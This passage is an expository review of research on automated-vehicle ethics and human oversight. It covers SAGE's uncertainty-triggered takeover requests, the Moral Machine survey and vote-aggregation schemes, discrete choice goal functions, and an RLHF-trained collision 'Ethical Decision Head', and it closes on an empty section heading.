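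The expert was again a policy, which Hu and colleagues trained separately by standard reinforcement learning. None of the other methods in the table had an expert, and Hu and colleagues do not report how well theirs drove. If it drove far better than the standard learner in the table, much of SAGE's advantage may come from the expert's skill. If it drove no better, the method of choosing and weighting its corrections must have added a great deal. A version of SAGE that called the same expert at random, or at a fixed level of fear, would help to separate these explanations, but the comparison does not include one.

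The third experiment came closer to human help. Hu and colleagues trained the expert policy with HG-DAgger, using human driving and human corrections, though no person was there to respond when SAGE handed over. In the test, a pedestrian stepped into the car's path from in front of a truck at the roadside. The standard learner still hit the pedestrian in some runs after long training. As SAGE trained, it left more time before a possible collision, and its speed went from hesitant to steady. The software met this single type of hazard repeatedly, so the experiment is better evidence that SAGE can learn a rare event from repetition than that it can cope with one the first time.

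The fourth experiment tested the system on a real robot vehicle, which moved indoors at less than half a metre per second. Its tasks were to pass through a narrow gap, go round a barrier, and avoid a second robot that either crossed its path repeatedly or approached head-on and then cut in. The table gives the number of successes for each method in 20 attempts at each task.

| Method | Narrow gap | Barrier | Crossing robot | Robot cutting in |
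|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| HG-DAgger | 20 | 17 | 16 | 17 |
| Conventional planner (TEB) | 20 | 20 | 8 | 10 |
| Standard learner (SAC) | 13 | 12 | 11 | 11 |

Only this experiment compares SAGE with other methods that learn from an expert's interventions. Across all four tasks, HG-DAgger succeeded 70 times out of 80 and SAGE 80 times, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. Each task had 20 attempts, so a perfect score is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14% on that task. Hu and colleagues do not say who or what the expert was.

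The robot also improved on its expert. When the other robot crossed its path, the expert usually stopped abruptly. Over nine rounds of practice, SAGE learned to pass behind the other robot without stopping.

### Could a person be the expert?

In the route and Waymo experiments, a computer policy acted as the expert, so the headline figures do not show that people could fill the role. A policy running in the same simulator can take over within a single time step, however long it has waited between calls. A person who has been looking elsewhere must first work out what is happening, and SAGE's forecasts cover only a short period. Hu and colleagues do not test how much warning a person would need.

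The best evidence about people comes from experiments by Wu and colleagues, in which 40 participants guided a learner in a driving simulator. Its final reward was 31.9% better than the same algorithm achieved without guidance. Some participants supervised closely and intervened in about 25% of steps. When they could disengage for a while between interventions, they intervened in about 15%. The learner still ended at the same level, and the participants reported a lighter workload. This is encouraging for a system like SAGE, which is meant to need a person only occasionally.

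Wu and colleagues also concluded that the method doesn't require people to be particularly skilled, but this conclusion is less certain. Learners guided by proficient participants had an average reward of −0.21, compared with −0.48 for those guided by the other participants. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11), but with so few participants the test could easily have missed a real effect. Huang and colleagues' safety argument, by contrast, assumes an expert who rarely misses a dangerous moment and rarely acts unsafely after taking over. They used a single driver with seven years' experience.

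People also pass on habits they didn't mean to teach. Li, Peng and Zhou found that their software drove more cautiously than software trained without a person and often gave way at junctions. They attribute this to people usually rescuing a car by slowing it down. Training the software is also tiring for people. Participants rested for at least three hours after each session of nearly an hour.

In all of these studies, people chose when to step in. SAGE would have them wait until the software requested a takeover, which is closer to how remote workers answer requests from commercial fleets. None of the experiments measured how well people drive when they do not choose the moment of takeover.

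### Confidently wrong

SAGE can call for help only when its own estimates indicate a problem. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that fear may be wrong when the sensors are faulty, perception is badly degraded or a scene is highly unusual, and that the expert may then take over late or unnecessarily. These are also the conditions in which a car most needs help. The researchers describe SAGE as a way to reduce risk, not a guarantee of safety.

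Part of the problem is how SAGE measures uncertainty. Suppose one network in the world model predicts that a cyclist will swerve a metre to the left round a pothole, and another predicts a metre to the right, each with a spread of ten centimetres. SAGE averages the predictions, which puts the cyclist straight ahead, and averages the spreads, which gives an uncertainty of ten centimetres. This discards the two-metre disagreement, which is the clearest sign that the prediction is unreliable. The doubt that Kelly and colleagues measured comes from disagreement between networks, so it would be better suited to detecting unreliable predictions of this kind.

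Disagreement between the networks does not help, though, if they all make the same mistake. If the software mistook a crouching child for a bollard, the world model would predict no movement, and the prediction error would stay close to zero until the child moved. SAGE's calculation would not trigger a call for help before then.

Curiosity also rises late, because the software can compute a prediction error only after the next situation has arrived. In the experiment with the parked truck, the software chose an action every half second, during which a car travelling at 10 metres per second covers 5 metres. Until the pedestrian emerges, the road matches the prediction. Fear can rise earlier, but only if the world model has learned that people may step out near parked trucks.

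SAGE may also stop treating unfamiliar surroundings as novel too soon, because it compares each prediction error with a running average of recent ones. On a long drive through such surroundings, that average would rise, and an error that lowered the threshold in the first minute might hardly affect it in the twentieth, even if the software had learned nothing in between.

It is still unclear how often such failures happen. Kelly and colleagues checked whether their threshold separated safer positions from more dangerous ones. Hu and colleagues show fear rising in selected cases and falling as training proceeds, but they do not report how many dangers the fear signal missed or how many takeovers were unnecessary. A developer would need both figures before relying on the signal to summon a person.

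### Danger and moral difficulty

Even a perfectly calibrated fear signal would measure only danger. When a car cuts in sharply, the signal is high but the decision is morally easy, because everyone agrees that the software should avoid the crash. Passing close to a cyclist may be a harder moral decision, but if the world model predicts no contact and no broken rule, the signal stays low and the system doesn't call a person. The software could also give way to some pedestrians less often than to others without any rise in the signal.

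SAGE's inputs in these experiments also left out much of what a moral judgement would need. In the parked-truck simulation, the software received the distance to the nearest object in each of 36 directions, its own speed, and the distance and direction to its goal. A pedestrian and a post at the same distance would have produced the same reading. On the second route, the software received the distance, heading and speed of nearby vehicles but not their type, so it could not distinguish an ambulance, which it should let through, from a delivery van.

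The safety cost is just as coarse. In the Waymo experiment it was 1 for a collision and 1 for leaving the road, regardless of who might be hurt. In one scene that Hu and colleagues illustrate, the expert avoided a crash with an aggressive lane change to the right. That counts as a success, but the results don't measure how such manoeuvres affected other drivers. Huang and colleagues' cost for disturbing traffic shows that a developer can include other people's interests, but someone first has to decide which interests count and how much.

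If a system like SAGE asked for help with moral questions, it would need a signal that one had arisen, such as two available paths with similar total risk that falls on different people. It would also need to learn the right lesson from the answer. The indoor robot stopped waiting for the machine that crossed its path once it learned that going round behind it was just as safe and took less time. If a human expert had stopped to let a frail pedestrian cross without feeling hurried, the software would have received the same kind of correction, and further training could have removed the courtesy in the same way unless the reward included the pedestrian's comfort. A takeover records what the person did but not why, which is one reason some researchers ask people directly which behaviour they prefer.

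## The Moral Machine: public judgements about whom to spare

In the trolley problem, a long-standing thought experiment in philosophy, a runaway tram will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. If only outcomes matter, the bystander should divert it. Someone who believes in a strict duty not to kill may refuse, because diverting the tram would kill a person who would otherwise live. In a collision dilemma, an automated vehicle takes the bystander's place.

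The Moral Machine, a website built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, presented such dilemmas to the public. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions that 2.3 million visitors from 233 countries and territories made between June 2016 and December 2017.

### The task

Each visitor saw drawings of two possible outcomes for a car whose brakes had failed. In one example, staying on course would kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who were crossing against the signal, while swerving would kill the man, woman and boy in the car. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred in each of the 13 dilemmas in a session.

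The website built the dilemmas from 20 characters, including doctors, homeless people, criminals, dogs and cats, in groups of one to five. Each session had 13 dilemmas, one entirely random and two on each of six contrasts: humans or pets, more lives or fewer, young or old, women or men, fit or unfit, and high or low social status. The website also varied at random whether the car had to swerve to save a group, whether the potential victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

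This random variation lets researchers isolate the effect of a single factor. To measure the effect of age, Awad and colleagues subtracted the share of cases in which visitors spared the old characters from the share in which they spared the young ones, averaging over the other factors. The result was 0.49. Since one group always survives, visitors spared the young about 74.5% of the time and the old about 25.5%.

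The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. People most often spared a baby, a girl, a boy and a pregnant woman. The probability of being spared was 0.15 higher for a girl on her own than for an adult. Visitors favoured people who were crossing legally and, less strongly, women over men and athletes over overweight people. They also favoured executives over homeless people. The preferences for pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course were so weak that Awad and colleagues doubted their relevance to policy.

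### Differences between countries

Age, education, gender, income, politics and religion made little difference to the answers of the 492,921 visitors who completed a survey about themselves. None of these traits reversed a preference. For example, both men and women tended to spare women, though women did so more often.

Preferences varied more by country. Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French ties. The preferences for sparing young people and high-status people were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. Southern respondents also strongly favoured sparing women and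 fit people, and had a weaker preference than others for sparing humans over pets.

Some of these differences correlate with social conditions. People in more individualistic cultures had a stronger preference for saving the larger group. People in richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less inclined to spare pedestrians who crossed illegally, and people in countries with more economic inequality favoured high-status characters more. The correlations were moderate, between about 0.3 and 0.5. They suggest that people weren't just clicking carelessly, but they also make it harder to treat the answers as moral guidance, since few people would defend saving an executive before a homeless person because their country is unequal.

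### Turning answers into decisions

Awad and colleagues offered their results as a starting point for public debate. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18,254,285 of the answers, from 1,303,778 visitors, to build a system that could choose for a car. They argue that since ethicists cannot agree on the right principles, software can follow a collective view combined from many people's opinions. The system would decide only when the car could not avoid a crash and the law did not settle what it should do.

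The system describes each outcome with 23 numbers, which give the count of each character type, the total, whether the group is in the car, and whether it is crossing legally. It then estimates how much weight each visitor, or voter, gives to each number. Multiplying the numbers by the weights and adding up the results gives the outcome a score. The larger the gap between two scores, the more likely the voter is to choose the higher one:

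chance of choosing x over z = Φ(score of x − score of z)

Here Φ(d) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below d. Suppose a voter gives a weight of 1.0 to sparing a child, 0.6 to an adult and 0.3 to an elderly person, and ignores everything else. In the example with the failed brakes, sparing the man, woman and boy scores 2.2, and sparing the three elderly pedestrians scores 0.9. The gap is 1.3, so the voter would spare the passengers about 90% of the time. Learning starts from the voter's actual answers and finds the weights that make them most likely.

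Noothigattu and colleagues then average the weights of all the voters in advance, because a car about to crash has no time to run 1.3 million models. The car would score each available outcome with the average weights and choose the one with the highest score. They prove that most common voting rules, applied to the averaged model, would select the same outcome. The choice of voting rule therefore matters much less than the decision to average.

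The researchers tested the averaging by comparing its choices with the results of applying a standard voting rule to a large sample of the individual models. The two agreed in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% with ten, so averaging loses little information from the individual models. The test did not measure whether the models match what the voters would really choose, or whether the choices are right.

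The individual models are the weak point because each voter gave only about 14 answers, too few to estimate 23 weights reliably. In a simpler simulation with 10 weights per voter, the models led to the correct group decision 84.3% of the time when trained on 30 answers per voter, and 92.4% when trained on 100.

*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) presents a model that infers more from a few answers by assuming that members of a group resemble one another. The model breaks characters down into 18 more abstract features, so that a female doctor counts as both "female" and "doctor". It treats the weights each person gives these features as a draw from a bell-shaped distribution around a group norm, such as a country's. It also estimates which weights are correlated, so if people who favour pregnant women usually favour babies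 too, an answer about a pregnant woman changes the estimate for babies.

In a test, Kim and colleagues trained the model on each person's first eight answers and predicted the other five. The predictions improved as the researchers added people to the group, up to 128. The model predicted better than one that gave everyone the same weights and one that treated each person as unrelated to the rest. People also took longer over dilemmas that the model rated close to 50–50, which suggests that it partly captures how hard a choice feels. But when someone with unusual views has given only a few answers, the model pulls its estimate towards the group norm and makes that person look more conventional than they are.

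### What happens to a minority

Averaging can also shrink a minority's influence. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) analysed a population of two groups, each with uniform preferences. They represented each group's weights as an arrow and measured disagreement by the angle between the two arrows, from 0 degrees when the groups agree about everything to 180 degrees when they agree about nothing.

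By their formula, a minority has less influence the more it disagrees with the majority. If the minority makes up 25% of the population and its arrow is at right angles to the majority's, the averaged system makes the choice the minority prefers in about 20% of disputes. If the angle widens to 150 degrees, the share falls to about 9%.

The result is worse if the groups report their preferences strategically. A majority that wants a mild preference for the young, and expects the minority to push the other way, can cancel the minority's influence by claiming a stronger preference than it has. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever the two groups settle on reports that neither would change, the majority wins every dispute. They discuss an alternative in which the system picks a voter at random and follows that person's preferences. This gives nobody a reason to lie, but it has serious drawbacks.

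Proportional influence is a demanding standard. If the two groups voted on each dilemma, the minority would lose every time, so averaging honest answers gives it more influence than majority rule would. Visitors to the Moral Machine also had little reason to answer strategically, because no car would act on their answers. They would have a reason if a regulator announced that the next survey would set the rules.

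### Objections to the answers themselves

Visitors to the website were not a representative sample. Of the 586,000 who gave demographic details, 27% were women, and most users were college-educated and in their twenties or thirties. Awad and colleagues reply that the differences between countries match known cultural patterns. They also reweighted the American answers to match the US population by gender, age, income and education. This left the direction and order of the effects unchanged, except for the choice between passengers and pedestrians. The exception is awkward because no other contrast in the experiment sets a car's customers against everyone else.

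Awad and colleagues add that their sample resembles the people likely to use automated vehicles first. This resemblance matters to manufacturers, since people may refuse to buy a car that would sacrifice them. It is less useful to regulators, who must also protect pedestrians with no interest in the technology.

The website also offered no way to ask for equal treatment. A visitor who wanted the car to ignore age still had to choose between a young group and an old one. Awad and colleagues point out that people could follow any rule they liked, including always letting the car go straight on. That rule does ignore age, but the averages don't show how many people followed it. Suppose half the visitors always spared the young and the other half paid no attention to age. The young would then survive 75% of the time and the old 25%, a difference of 0.50, which is almost exactly what the experiment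 found. The average would look much the same if everyone leaned moderately towards the young. A policymaker would want to know which of these was true, because in the first case half the public would reject a rule favouring the young.

Visitors also knew for certain who was a child, who was a doctor and who would die. Awad and colleagues call this technologically unrealistic but say they needed it to keep the experiment manageable. A real car has only probabilities. One path might carry a 10% chance of killing someone who is probably a child, and another a 20% chance of killing someone who is probably elderly. An effect of 0.49 for age is not enough to choose between them, because nobody asked visitors how much extra risk to an old person they would accept to protect a young one. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that their system also does not account for probabilities or degrees of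 harm.

Awad and colleagues also note that they measured preferences before automated vehicles had faced such dilemmas on the road. People may think differently once a crash has killed a real person.

Even perfect data on people's preferences would not settle what a car ought to do, as Awad and colleagues accept. They say policymakers need not follow public opinion, but should know when they are going against it and be ready to explain why. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving, for instance, rejects any distinction by age, and Awad and colleagues expect a strong backlash if a car there ever sacrifices children.

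Noothigattu and colleagues rely on public opinion more heavily, since their system would act on it. They expect that combining many voters will cancel out much of the noise from careless or poorly informed answers. That is reasonable for random errors but not for shared prejudices. If most people favour executives over homeless people, averaging preserves the bias and gives it the authority of a vote. Noothigattu and colleagues recognise that using gender and profession is contentious, and their system puts legal limits first. But if the law forbids weighing personal traits, most of the 23 numbers can't be used, leaving little more than how many people are at risk, whether they are in the car, and whether they were crossing legally.

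### Asking about a wider set of values

The Moral Machine recorded what people chose but not why. Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025), in *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, point out that visitors may have spared children because children are less able to get out of the way, or because they have lived less of their lives. These reasons would lead to different rules, since only the first would also protect a frail 80-year-old.

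The researchers, based mainly in the Netherlands, wanted a list of values that would explain such choices. They drew the first version from medical ethics, since doctors must also decide who gets scarce help. This version included physical and psychological harm, responsibility for causing the danger, obedience to traffic law, damage to the car and delay. They then asked 100 people, recruited on campus, to rate how relevant each value was in both life-and-death and ordinary driving scenes, and to suggest any values that were missing.

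Participants suggested adding environmental harm and energy efficiency. Their ratings for four of the values, including physical harm and legality, differed between life-and-death scenes and ordinary ones. Weights taken only from fatal dilemmas may therefore be wrong for most driving.

Gros and colleagues want to put these values into an ethical goal function, a formula that scores each possible action:

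score = sum over all values of weight × how well the action does on that value

The formula can include duties as well as outcomes, because breaking a rule can have its own weight. Anyone can also see the reasons for a result by checking which value determined it. To use the formula, someone has to supply the weights.

### How discrete choice modelling finds the weights

In discrete choice modelling, researchers work out what people value from the options they pick. People often find it hard to say how much worse a serious traffic violation is than a minor injury, but they can choose between two actions that differ in both. After enough choices, a statistical model can find the weights for each factor that best account for them.

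In *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* (December 2025), Gros, Kester and colleagues used this method with 89 people at a Dutch university, mostly students aged 18 to 24. Each participant read 24 scenarios and, for each one, chose between two actions or having the car do nothing. The actions differed in six respects: physical harm, psychological harm, the victim's responsibility for the danger, the victim's age, the legality of the car's action, and environmental harm. The researchers dropped two participants who failed attention checks and analysed the remaining 2,088 choices.

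The model adds up the weights for each action to get its utility, a number for how attractive it is. The chance that someone chooses action A over action B is then:

chance of A = e^(utility of A) / (e^(utility of A) + e^(utility of B))

For example, two actions might cause the same minor physical harm. Action A is fully legal (0.02) but leaves someone with severe trauma (−1.99), so its utility is −1.97. Action B is a severe traffic violation (−0.99) but causes only low distress (−0.19), so its utility is −1.18. If the actions are otherwise alike, the formula gives A a 31% chance of being chosen and B a 69% chance. By these estimates, most participants would want the car to break the law to spare someone severe trauma. The calculation leaves out the option of doing nothing, which participants chose only 3.4% of the time.

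Gros and colleagues fitted one set of weights for scenarios with a severe injury or death and another for those with at most a minor injury. The table shows how much each change lowered an action's utility.

| Change | Severe injury or death | Minor injury or none |
|---|---|---|
| Death instead of severe injury | 1.15 | – |
| Minor injury instead of none | – | 1.12 |
| Severe trauma instead of moderate distress | 0.55 | 1.46 |
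| Victim not responsible instead of fully responsible | 1.89 | 0.49 |
| Victim a child instead of over 80 | 1.30 | 0.32 |
| Severe traffic violation instead of a legal action | 1.87 | 1.01 |
| High environmental harm instead of minimal | 0.60 | 0.66 |

As in the Moral Machine, people favoured the young, and more strongly when lives were at stake. In the serious scenarios, a severe violation such as running a red light counted for more than the difference between a severe injury and a death. Yet when Gros and colleagues asked which considerations should always count, every participant named physical harm and only 13% named legality, while 21% thought legality should never count.

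One possible explanation is that the model could not separate the values cleanly. In the serious scenarios, 13 pairs of estimates were so closely correlated that the researchers removed or merged several of them before testing the model's predictions. The individual weights are therefore unreliable and should not be used in a car. The study does show that the method can produce a usable formula from a modest number of choices.

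The simplified models correctly predicted 63.8% of choices between the two actions, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement among participants was only 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers usually want at least 0.67 before drawing even tentative conclusions. Gros and colleagues attribute the low score more to real moral disagreement than to poor data, and the low rate of failed attention checks supports this interpretation. Some of the disagreement may reflect uncertainty, since several participants admitted that they might answer differently if they saw the same scenario again.

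Participants were especially uneasy about age. They often called it an ethically problematic basis for decisions, but it still influenced their choices. This matters for the Moral Machine, where choices were the only evidence, because people may show a preference in a forced choice that they would not want built into a car.

The way researchers present a dilemma can also affect people's answers. Some participants in the Dutch study said that seeing the situation would have made them more confident. Gros and colleagues cite earlier work comparing text, drawings and 3D animations, in which the more immersive formats often made people more willing to sacrifice a few to save many. They suggest that virtual reality could improve people's understanding of the scenarios. Someone steering a simulated car may therefore choose differently from someone reading a description or clicking on a cartoon.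 It isn't obvious which answer a programmer should use, because the driver has a better sense of the event but the reader has had time to think.

### Physical harm first

The goal function uses the weights only when both actions fall in the same category of harm. If one action risks severe injury or death and the other at most a minor injury, it picks the less harmful one, regardless of the law, the victim's age or who is responsible.

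Gros and colleagues based this rule on a pilot study in which physical harm outweighed everything else. The main experiment could not test it, because no scenario offered a choice between the two categories. The rule is plausible when the outcomes are certain. But on the road, almost any manoeuvre carries a tiny chance of killing someone, so engineers would have to decide how likely a death must be before a situation counts as serious. If they set the threshold at one in a thousand, a risk just above that figure would override every other value, while a risk just below it would override none. Gros and colleagues acknowledge that there would be grey areas and that a car could misclassify a situation.

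### Letting society revise the goals

Gros and colleagues do not expect to get the weights right on the first attempt, so they propose a socio-technological feedback loop, in which people's reactions to the vehicle's decisions lead to changes in its goals. The loop has four parts. Governance sets legal and moral limits, design turns public preferences into rules, development builds and checks the system, and operation feeds experience on the road back into the other three.

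Gros and colleagues next plan a simulation in which people watch the car's decisions and learn which values determined them. If participants keep objecting to decisions that depend on the victim's responsibility, for example, the researchers might change the weight given to responsibility, make it vary with the victim's age, or add a value they had missed. Showing the reasons improves on the Moral Machine because people can object to the reasoning as well as the result. The researchers have not yet tested this process, so there is no evidence on whether the weights would stabilise with repeated feedback or keep changing in response to the latest crash in the news.

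They also expect each country to derive its own weights. This respects local opinion but could have odd results. The Moral Machine puts Spain in the Western cluster and France in the Southern one, so a car using local preferences might give more weight to sparing young people after crossing from Spain into France.

Someone also has to choose whose reactions count. In their earlier paper, Gros and colleagues proposed that a legislature or other governing body appoint people to represent society's values. If students on one campus agree as little as these did, two panels could easily produce different weights, and whoever appointed the panel would influence how the car behaves.

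## The Ethical Decision Head: ethics learned from human preferences

Gros and colleagues turned people's choices into a formula with a readable weight for each value. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead uses the choices to train a neural network called a reward model. People compare pairs of behaviours, and the reward model learns to predict which one they would prefer. A policy then learns to behave in ways that the reward model scores highly. AI companies commonly use RLHF to train chatbots.

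In August 2026, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues at Stony Brook University applied the method to collision dilemmas. *The Ethical Decision Head* describes a component that would override a car's ordinary driving software when braking can no longer prevent a crash. The researchers trained it on two people's preferences and found that it often failed to minimise casualties. Their explanation is that the software learned ethics "as humans live it" from raters who rewarded self-sacrifice and inaction.

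### How the component learns

The researchers started with a codebook, a set of rules for writing scenarios and deciding the correct action in each. They wrote 200 scenarios in which a crash is unavoidable and coded each one as 40 numbers, such as the car's speed, its lane position, the number of passengers and the number of pedestrians on each path. Each scenario is a single choice between staying on course, swerving left and swerving right. The researchers trained the policy on 160 of the scenarios and tested it on the other 40. CARLA, a driving simulator, can supply the same kinds of numbers, but this experiment did not include any simulated driving.

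The codebook gives each scenario two correct answers, one for each ethical theory. The utilitarian answer is the action that hits the fewest pedestrians, which means swerving left in 100 scenarios, staying on course in 60 and swerving right in 40. The duty-based answer, which Mbrice and colleagues call Kantian, is always to stay on course.

Neither answer records what people prefer, so two people from a college population, who had not formally studied these theories, compared pairs of trajectories and picked the more ethically appropriate one in each pair.

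The reward model gives every action in a scenario a score. A standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, converts the scores into a prediction of the rater's choice:

chance of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose the reward model scores staying on course at 1.2 and swerving left at 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the formula predicts that a rater will prefer staying on course 69% of the time. If the rater prefers staying on course, training widens the gap a little. If the rater prefers swerving, training narrows the gap by more, because that choice had a predicted probability of only 31%.

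With two options, this is the formula Gros and colleagues used, except that here a network computes each score and outputs no reasons for it.

The policy then practises for two million decisions, trying to earn the highest reward:

reward = 0.3 × safety reward + 0.7 × learned reward

The safety reward comes from fixed rules that the researchers wrote, and the learned reward is the reward model's rescaled score. If the safety rules give swerving left 1 point more than staying on course, and the reward model gives it 0.5 points less, the swerve earns 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = −0.05 relative to staying. The policy therefore learns to stay on course, although the rules favoured the swerve by twice as much as the reward model disfavoured it.

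### What the policy did

Mbrice and colleagues found that the trained policy matched the utilitarian answers in 17 of 40 test scenarios (42.5%). They then trained a policy without the raters, directly on the reward they had designed, and its accuracy peaked at 90.3%.

These figures aren't quite comparable, since one is a test result and the other is the highest point of a training curve. (A single pass through 40 test scenarios could give 90% or 92.5%, but not 90.3%.) Even so, this probably doesn't explain a gap of nearly 48 points.

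The lower score, 42.5%, is poor. Always swerving left would match the utilitarian answer in 50% of the full set, and always staying on course would match it in 30%. With only 40 test scenarios, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 29% to 58%, a range that includes the rate expected from choosing among the three actions at random.

### Preference or training failure?

According to Mbrice and colleagues, the policy favoured self-sacrifice over minimising casualties in about half the scenarios. They link this to omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by action more harshly than equal harm that results from inaction. On their account, the raters had this bias and the policy learned it from them.

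The policy's choices suggest a simpler explanation. It never swerved left in any of the 200 scenarios, and left was the utilitarian answer in 100 of them, so its accuracy could not exceed 50%, whatever the cause. Accuracy levelled off near that limit during training, so the policy must have minimised casualties in most of the other scenarios, including many that called for a swerve to the right. This does not fit a dislike of intervening, which should discourage swerving in either direction.

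The raters may have wanted to avoid the left in particular because, where people drive on the right, swerving left can mean swerving into oncoming traffic. That would be a real preference, but neither omission bias nor a taste for self-sacrifice.

Self-sacrifice is also hard to reconcile with how the researchers scored the policy. The utilitarian answer is based only on pedestrians, so a car that steered into a wall to spare them would match it even if everyone on board died. Raters who favoured self-sacrifice should therefore have increased the score. Mbrice and colleagues do not say how they identified self-sacrifice when the choices were straight, left and right.

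They give a second explanation of what went wrong. As training continued, the learned reward levelled off while performance on the utilitarian measure kept falling, which they describe as "overfitting to human preference noise". Overfitting means that a model has learned accidents of its training examples instead of the pattern behind them. Elsewhere they say that the behaviour is not a product of model failure. But if the reward model fitted noise, the policy did not learn the raters' morality from it.

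The duty-based condition was meant to rule out a fault in the training software. Its correct answer never changed, so a policy that ignored the scenario would have scored 100%. Mbrice and colleagues accept that this is not evidence of Kantian reasoning. It is also a weak check on the software, because the fault in question is a policy that ignores one of its options. Direct training on the designed reward is a better check, because it shows that the 40 numbers contain enough information and that a policy can learn when to swerve left. That narrows the problem to the raters' choices or the reward model, but doesn't show which.

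The raters' choices would be the best evidence, but the paper reports neither what they chose nor how many pairs they judged. If the two raters did strongly prefer inaction, they were unusual, because visitors to the Moral Machine barely favoured staying on course and participants in the Dutch study rarely chose to do nothing. An unusual result is quite possible with only two people, and Mbrice and colleagues say their finding applies to these two raters and not to people in general.

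The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that a policy can move away from its designers' goal while the learned reward still looks good. A developer who watched only that reward would have missed the problem.

### A replication that could tell

The easiest test would be to replace the two raters with a program that always prefers the path with fewer pedestrian casualties, and give the reward model the same number of pairs as before. If the policy still never swerved left, the raters' morals could not be the cause. If it did learn to swerve left, that would suggest the raters' choices were involved. The researchers could then check whether those choices formed a pattern by keeping some of them out of training and seeing how well the reward model predicted them. Good predictions would point to a real preference, and poor ones to noise.

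They could also flip every scenario and choice left to right and train again. A policy that followed its data would now avoid the right. If it still avoided the left, that would suggest a fault in the software, such as an error in how it encodes the action. Training several times from different random starting points would show whether the result was due to chance.

Even a consistent preference would need interpreting, because it could reflect a willingness to sacrifice oneself or a preference for not acting. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) describe a way to separate a preference for inaction from a preference for an outcome. In one of their examples, a friend can end the suffering of a badly injured deer. In one version the friend waits for your instruction, and in the other the friend will go ahead unless you object. If you want the deer's suffering to end, you would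 give the instruction in the first version and stay silent in the second. If you stay silent in both, you are avoiding action whatever happens to the deer.

Lee and colleagues gave eight language models 218 such pairs. Gemini-2.0-Flash recommended inaction both times in 6% of pairs, the lowest share, and Gemma-3-12B did so in 55%, the highest. Gemini also recommended acting both times in 23% of pairs, so a model with a low rate of omission bias can still show the opposite bias.

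The same design would work for the car. In one version, the car is heading for a pedestrian and can swerve into a wall, killing its passenger. In the other, it is heading for the wall and can swerve into the pedestrian. A rater who favours self-sacrifice would have the car swerve only in the first version, while one who favours inaction would have it stay on course in both. Having several dozen raters judge the same pairs would show whether either pattern was common.

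### Ratings of ordinary driving

Other groups have used human judgements to train or score software on scenes where a crash isn't certain. Waymo's *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) contains 4,021 short recordings of rare situations, such as debris on the road or a cyclist losing control. For each scene they rated, trained raters selected three possible five-second paths, including at least one good one, and scored them against explicit criteria. Every path starts with 10 points. The raters deduct 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency, and may deduct more if a path has several faults.

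A new driving model earns a rated path's score if it stays close to that path, and less if it strays. The minimum score is 4, so following a path rated 0 earns as much as following one rated 4. The deductions also contain a moral judgement, because needless braking and inefficiency together take off as many points as a single safety fault. But anyone who disagrees can see the numbers and argue for different ones, whereas at Stony Brook each rater decided what "more ethically appropriate" meant.

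Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2025), in *Poutine*, trained a driving model on Waymo's ratings. They had only 479 rated scenes, not many more than the 200 scenarios in the Stony Brook study. The model's average score on Waymo's test scenes rose from 7.91 to 7.99. It had little room to improve, since before this step it had already scored 8.12 on another set of Waymo scenes, where the recorded drives scored 8.13. In a separate run, the researchers trained on 416 of the rated scenes, and scores also improved on the 63 they had kept back. A few hundred rated scenes can thus be enough to adjust software that already drives well, which is easier than teaching a policy from scratch what to do in a crash.

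Like the Stony Brook researchers, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) used pairwise choices in *DriveCritic*. In many of their pairs, a human driver had edged out of the lane to get past something, and the alternative was to stay in the lane and make less progress. The rater nearly always preferred the human's path, so a model could have done well by always favouring the path that left the lane. To prevent this, the researchers added mirror pairs, in which the human stayed in the lane and the alternative left it. Balancing left and right swerves would have been a similar precaution for the Ethical Decision Head.

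Their trained judge, a model that takes images and text, matched the rater's choice on 76.0% of 1,166 test pairs, compared with 41.4% for a standard rule-based score. The rater had preferred the human's path in 912 of those pairs, so always picking the human's path would have matched 78.2%. The judge's input did not identify the human's path, but the judge may have learned to recognise human driving, because the researchers had labelled the human's path as better in every lane pair in the training set. The only rater was the paper's main author, and Song and colleagues did not measure whether other people would have agreed.

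The question raters answer matters as much as the number of raters. In *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) set out to make a car drive in an "aggressive" style. Working with the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, they gathered 4,489 clips of such driving, partly by finding moments when drivers had taken over from the software. They then rewarded a model for staying close to what the human driver had done. In 199 scenes, five professional annotators judged whether the retrained model's path or the original's better fitted the requested style. On average, the retrained model did at least as well as the original in 75.2% of scenes, compared with 65.3% for a version that only learned to copy the clips.

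In one scene, the original model stayed behind vulnerable road users, while the retrained one planned to pass them in the opposite lane. This was a success by the question the annotators had to answer, but the training did not include the preferences of the people being overtaken. *DriveDPO* (2025) criticises the method for fitting a driving style without explicitly considering safety.

### When raters and a rule disagree

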